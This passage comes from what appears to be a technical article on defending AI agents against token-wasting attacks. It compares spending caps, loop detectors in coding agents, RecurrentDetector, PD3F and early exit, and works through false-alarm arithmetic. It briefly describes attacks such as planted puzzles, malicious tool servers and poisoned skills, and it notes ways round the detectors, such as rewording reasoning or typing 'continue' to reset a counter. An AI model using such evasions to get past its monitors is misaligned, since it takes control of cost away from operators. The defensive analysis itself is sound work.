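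The right percentile depends on what a failed task costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 legitimate tasks with a median cost of 10 cents and a spread of 2, and that each interrupted task takes $5 of an employee's time. A cap of 30 cents would interrupt about 565 tasks and cost the company about $2,800. A cap of $1 would interrupt four or five and cost about $22. If attackers affected 100 further tasks, the higher cap would let them waste an extra $70. The lower cap would save money only if they affected more than about 4,000 tasks.

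A company whose employees start every task can therefore set a generous cap. An attacker might easily start 4,000 conversations with a public chatbot, so its operator needs a tighter cap, or a separate limit for each visitor and each day, to keep the number of attacked tasks from growing freely.

High caps also allow more waste on tasks that were going to fail anyway. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that no model could solve than on those that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than 500,000. Some of the legitimate runs that a cap stops would therefore have produced nothing useful, so the share of interrupted runs overstates how much useful work a low cap prevents.

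The operator has to measure normal token use again after changing models. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. A cap set for GPT-5 could therefore stop much of their normal work, and a cap set for them would let an attacker waste many more tokens on GPT-5.

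## Detecting loops and wasted reasoning

A cap high enough for legitimate work also lets an attacker waste a lot of resources before the run ends. Loop detection is meant to stop the run sooner by recognising the waste. Detectors rely on three kinds of signal, all of which ordinary work can also produce.

| Signal | What it catches | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text or internal activity within one response | A model stuck on the same words, or on slight variations of them | Tables, program code, long rows of identical digits |
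| Repeated tool calls across a run | An agent that keeps retrying a failed step | Waiting for a slow job, making the same edit in many files, testing a tool |
| Spending without progress | Steps that differ from one another but never advance the task | A hard problem, or a search that hasn't found anything yet |

Repetition is the easiest sign of waste to measure, but many attacks produce little of it. ReasoningBomb's puzzles lead to varied reasoning, and monitors flagged under 3% of cases in the study of malicious tool servers. Lack of progress is a better sign, but software can seldom measure it directly. *pi loop police*, a community package for the coding agent Pi, relies on rough substitutes. It blocks a file read if at least 40% of the last ten reads were rereads of files that hadn't changed since the agent first opened them. It also reacts when the model's reasoning stays at least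 85% similar over four turns. An agent comparing two long files could easily trigger the rule about rereading.

### Loop detectors in working agents

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, checks for all three signals. To detect repeated text, it divides the output into equal chunks. According to code comments by Google (2025), it reports a loop when the same chunk keeps appearing within a short distance, and it ignores code blocks because programs often repeat themselves. To detect repeated tool calls, it counts identical calls in a row. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, code from another agent modelled on Gemini CLI, puts the threshold at five. In long runs, Gemini CLI also asks a language model whether the recent steps are making progress.

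*feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by the developer aishaneeshah, made the response more gradual. When the program first detects a loop, it interrupts the model, describes the repetition and asks it to rethink its approach. If it detects another loop of any kind, it ends the run. According to the Gemini CLI documentation, loop detection is on by default and the number of turns in a session is unlimited by default. For a user who changes neither setting, the detector is therefore the main built-in limit on how long a run can last.

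The detector in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, examines everything since the user's last message. It is also on by default and can halt the run. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a simpler rule for the personal assistant that Dong and Lu attacked.

| Agent | Pattern | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Same tool and arguments in a row | 5 | Feedback to the model, then a stop if it loops again |
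| OpenHands | Same action with the same result | 4 | Marks the run as stuck and can halt it |
| OpenHands | Same action with an error each time | 3 | As above |
| OpenHands | Messages in a row with no user input or progress | 3 | As above |
| OpenHands | Two actions and their results in alternation | 6 cycles | As above |
| OpenClaw | Same tool and arguments in a row | 3 | Adds a note to the tool's result |
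| OpenClaw | Same tool and arguments in a row | 20 | Refuses the call and ends the turn |

OpenHands also looks for repeated errors about an overfull context window. It compares the thought accompanying each action as well as the action itself, so an agent that repeats an action but rewords its reasoning may escape this check. In one version of the coding agent Crush, *loop_detection.go* reports a loop when the same tool-call signature appears more than five times in the last ten steps, even if the repeats aren't consecutive.

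OpenClaw never compares results, so it treats a status check that returns new information the same as one that doesn't. To allow for waiting, it exempts tools designed to poll or wait from loop detection. Third-party suppliers can also declare their own tools exempt, so an operator who distrusts a supplier can't rely on the exemption.

OpenClaw's current rule replaced more elaborate ones. Its older documentation describes detectors that looked for calls without progress, with thresholds of 10 and 20. The detectors were off by default because strict settings could block legitimate repeated calls. A later version added a guard that compared each call's result as well as its arguments, but the developers have since retired that too. The current rule misses any loop in which the calls vary, but it interrupts so little ordinary work that the developers can leave it on for everyone. According to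 a comment in koda_core's code, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model", but the comment is by a developer of a different tool and may be out of date.

### What users report

Even one slow command can cause a false alarm. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom describes a text search through a large code base that made Gemini CLI warn of a possible loop. The agent had called the tool only once, and the command ended with an error.

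Gemini CLI's model-based check also flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this partly to missing context. The checking model received the recent steps but not the user's request, so it couldn't identify repetition the user had asked for. It also had no instruction to compare the arguments of the calls, so it treated edits to different files as alike. The new version includes the request and instructs the model to compare arguments. An automated reviewer warned that including the request could expose the checking model to prompt injection, and the developers then marked the request off from the checker's instructions.

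The same change moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and the default interval from 3 turns to 10. The program varies the interval during a run, but if the intervals were fixed, a run of 100 turns would go from 24 checks to 7. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would fall from 21% to 7%. Starting later costs fairly little. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens with every call, ten more calls before the first check would add about 27 cents of input at Opus 5.5 prices with caching. SandyTao520 gives no false-alarm rates from before or after the change, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

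Users of Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, report similar problems with its loop detector. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a thread on the company's forum, the detector stopped the agent while it was trying to click a button off the edge of the page. Another user couldn't test a tool server because the detector reacted to calls to different tools on the same server. Cursor's staff called it a known issue. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector cut off a correct answer because an internet address written in binary contained a long row of zeros. In *How to disable loop detection?*, it stopped an agent that was playing a puzzle game.

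These reports show what kinds of work cause false alarms but not how often those alarms occur. People complain when a detector interrupts good work, but few would write about a loop that it stopped correctly. One participant in the Cursor thread defended the detector as a way to limit token use, but also got past it by typing "continue", which seemed to reset its counter.

### RecurrentDetector reads the model's internal activity

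A detector inside the model can catch repetition that isn't word for word. For each token, each neuron in certain layers is either active or inactive. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these patterns across the tokens of a response in six open models. In ordinary text, a token's pattern and the most similar pattern from another token agreed on about 85% of neurons. Once a model had entered a loop, the agreement rose above 95%.

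RecurrentDetector starts checking after 400 tokens, and 78% of responses in a collection of real conversations are no longer than that. It passes the similarity scores to a small classifier, which can stop the response. One check takes 0.36 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes 14 to 25 milliseconds to write a token. A loop that would otherwise reach a 4,000-token cap could therefore end after about 400 tokens.

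| Model | Loops caught | Normal responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% |

The paper reports a headline accuracy of 95.24%, but the detector missed 40% of loops on one Llama 2 model and 50% on the other. It is unclear whether the 2.6% rate applies to each check or to a whole response. The detector runs after every token, so a per-check rate would add up quickly in a long answer.

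Yu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks that their own search program had found, mostly strings of unrelated tokens. None were designed to evade detection. The test also doesn't show whether the detector would flag *Chatter Attack*'s reworded doubts. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a provider could use it but a customer of a commercial service couldn't.

### PD3F slows suspicious users down

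Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, look at how much a request uses instead of what it says. After each request, their system compares its running time *T*, peak load on the graphics card *G* and output length *L* with the averages for past harmless requests:

$$I_c = \frac{\sqrt{T^2+G^2+L^2}}{\sqrt{\bar T^2+\bar G^2+\bar L^2}}$$

A value of 5 means roughly five times the normal use. Unless the system rescales the three figures first, the output length dominates, because it runs to hundreds or thousands while a percentage never exceeds 100. A separate index compares the request's overall profile, including its input length and memory use, with the normal profile.

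Each user has a queue and a reputation score. Requests that look normal on both indexes raise the score, and requests that look abnormal on both lower it in proportion to *I<sub>c</sub>*. The server takes requests from the users with the highest scores first, and users who have waited a long time recover some of their score.

The score also sets the length at which the system starts to push a response towards its end:

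$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

Here *S<sub>u</sub>* is the user's score, *S*<sub>0</sub> is the score of a new user, and *L*<sub>min</sub> is twice the average harmless length. Suppose harmless responses average 500 tokens and the server's maximum is 8,000. A new user can then receive all 8,000 tokens without interference, a user with half the initial score can receive 4,500, and a user with a score of zero can receive 1,000. Beyond the user's limit, the system raises the probability of the stop token, and raises it more if the text repeats itself.

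The team simulated ten users with five requests each and tested three published attacks on six open models. The system identified 90% to 100% of attack requests, depending on the attack and the model. The table compares the system with a server that handles requests in order of arrival.

| Model | Overall throughput under attack | 50 ordinary requests, in order of arrival | 50 ordinary requests, PD3F |
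|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.6 times as high | 413 seconds | 351 seconds |
| Llama 70B | 2.1 times | 4,750 seconds | 7,916 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 times | 441 seconds | 465 seconds |
| Qwen 7B | 2.0 times | 532 seconds | 483 seconds |
| Qwen 14B | 1.3 times | 870 seconds | 721 seconds |
| Qwen 72B | 1.2 times | 3,815 seconds | 3,070 seconds |

Ordinary requests took 67% longer on Llama 70B, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that normal performance stays about the same without an attack. On Mistral, 5 to 7% of the requests the system flagged were harmless, which contradicts their claim that it produces no false positives.

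A reputation score works well against an attacker who sends hostile requests from one account, but badly against planted text or a malicious tool server, because the account with the abnormal usage then belongs to the victim. The system would slow the victim's later requests and shorten the answers to them.

### Early exit from reasoning

Another approach is to end the reasoning once the answer has settled. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) stopped models at different points in their reasoning and found three stages. In the first, the model has explored too little and often answers wrongly. In the second, it makes up for incomplete reasoning by writing a longer answer. In the third, the answer is short and stable, and further reasoning mostly rechecks it.

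To find the start of the last stage, Wei and colleagues watch the token that ends the reasoning. At each sentence, they rank every token in the vocabulary by its probability. They stop the reasoning when the end token meets any of four conditions:

- It ranks in the top 5.
- It ranks in the top 10, after ranking in the top 1,000, 100 and 50 at the three preceding steps.
- It ranks in the top 20 three times in a row.
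- It ranks in the top 50 six times in a row.

On competition mathematics and hard science questions, the method reduced token use by open models from the Qwen3 series by more than 30% on average, with equal or slightly better accuracy. The test covered ordinary inefficiency and included no attacks.

Early exit may help less against an attack. Its rules depend on the model becoming ready to stop, and a *Chatter Attack* prefix keeps the model returning to points of uncertainty. A planted puzzle gives the model a second problem to solve. Even if early exit also saved 30% under attack, it would reduce normal use by the same share, leaving the amplification factor unchanged. The survey of resource consumption threats by Zhang and colleagues finds few defences specifically for endless reasoning, and almost none for agents.

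### About 105 false alarms for each attack

A detector that performs well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm in real use if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, it will flag about 100 normal runs and probably the one attack, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

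In general, if a share *m* of runs is malicious and the detector flags a share *d* of malicious runs and a share *f* of normal ones, the number of false alarms for each true one is

$$\frac{(1-m)\,f}{m\,d}$$

The table keeps *d* at 95%.

| Malicious runs | 1% of normal runs flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

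Nobody knows what share of runs are malicious, but if 1 response in 10,000 were an attack, RecurrentDetector's average detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 312 false alarms for each true one. Its accuracy doesn't show this problem because more than a third of the prompts in the team's data caused loops.

A loop detector is much more useful for saving money than for identifying attackers. An accidental loop costs as much as one an attacker caused, so stopping it is just as useful. If 1 run in 100 gets stuck for any reason, the same detector raises only about one false alarm for each true one.

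The response to a flagged run should depend on what a false alarm costs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each interrupted task takes $5 of an employee's time. If 1 run in 10,000 is an attack, stopping every flagged run would cost about $500 to prevent 95% of one attack's damage. That is worthwhile only if an average attack would waste more than about $526. A query to the malicious tool server costs far less, at $2.86 on Claude Fable 5. An agent that can spend $50,000 within an hour could waste far more, so stopping it automatically makes sense despite the false alarms.

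A note to the model is much cheaper. Even if each note cost as much as a whole OpenClaw request in Dong and Lu's tests, 19 cents before discounts, 101 notes would cost about $19. But the model may ignore them. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a model that repeated a call after an error message had told it not to. Someone replied that such messages can become part of the loop and recommended that a person decide whether to resume. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, offers an intermediate step in its agent software. The agent runs its next turn on a stronger model, which may find a way out, and then returns to the cheaper one. A limit on these switches keeps an attacker from triggering them endlessly.

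Slowing a run limits the damage without ending the work. At the accounting agent's average of $3.33 per call, a limit of one call a minute would have held spending to about $200 an hour and given someone time to look into it. Slowing the run helps less when the agent has already rented servers that charge by the hour.

Asking a person works if alarms are rare. Checking 101 alarms at 30 seconds each takes about 50 minutes and finds at most one attack. On a scheduled run with nobody watching, asking the user has the same effect as stopping. For most agents, it therefore makes sense to warn the model first, ask the user or slow down if the pattern continues, and stop automatically only when spending is fast or the model has ignored the warning.

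### Comparing a run with others of its kind

Unusual resource use is easier to recognise with a baseline for the same task than with a single threshold for all tasks. Under the earlier estimates for caps, an alarm at three times the median would flag about 1 in 10,000 normal runs with a baseline from the same task. With a baseline from mixed tasks, it would flag about 565 in 10,000, though the spread used for mixed tasks was invented. A baseline for each task would therefore reduce the false alarms per caught attack from hundreds to about one, or probably somewhat more, since extreme runs are more common than assumed in those estimates.

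The other evidence is indirect, because none of it comes from measuring how well a baseline for each task detects attacks on working agents. Zhang and colleagues used a history of harmless requests to separate three attacks from normal traffic. The harmless requests formed two distinct clusters, so a single average would describe neither well. But they grouped requests by resource use, not by task, and their tests didn't include agents. In the study of stored tool output, a fixed turn limit interrupted long jobs, but a limit that adjusted to the growth of the context did not. Gemini CLI's developers followed the same reasoning when they showed the user's request to the checking model.

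A baseline also requires past runs, which a new task doesn't have. If the waste was there from the start, as with a poisoned skill installed on the first day, the baseline will include it and the attacked runs will look normal. Comparing the skill's token use with that of similar skills, or running the task once without it, could reveal the difference. Neither check helps much with OverServe's status tool, because an agent waiting for a directory that never settles behaves just like one waiting for a slow job, at least until the job should have finished.
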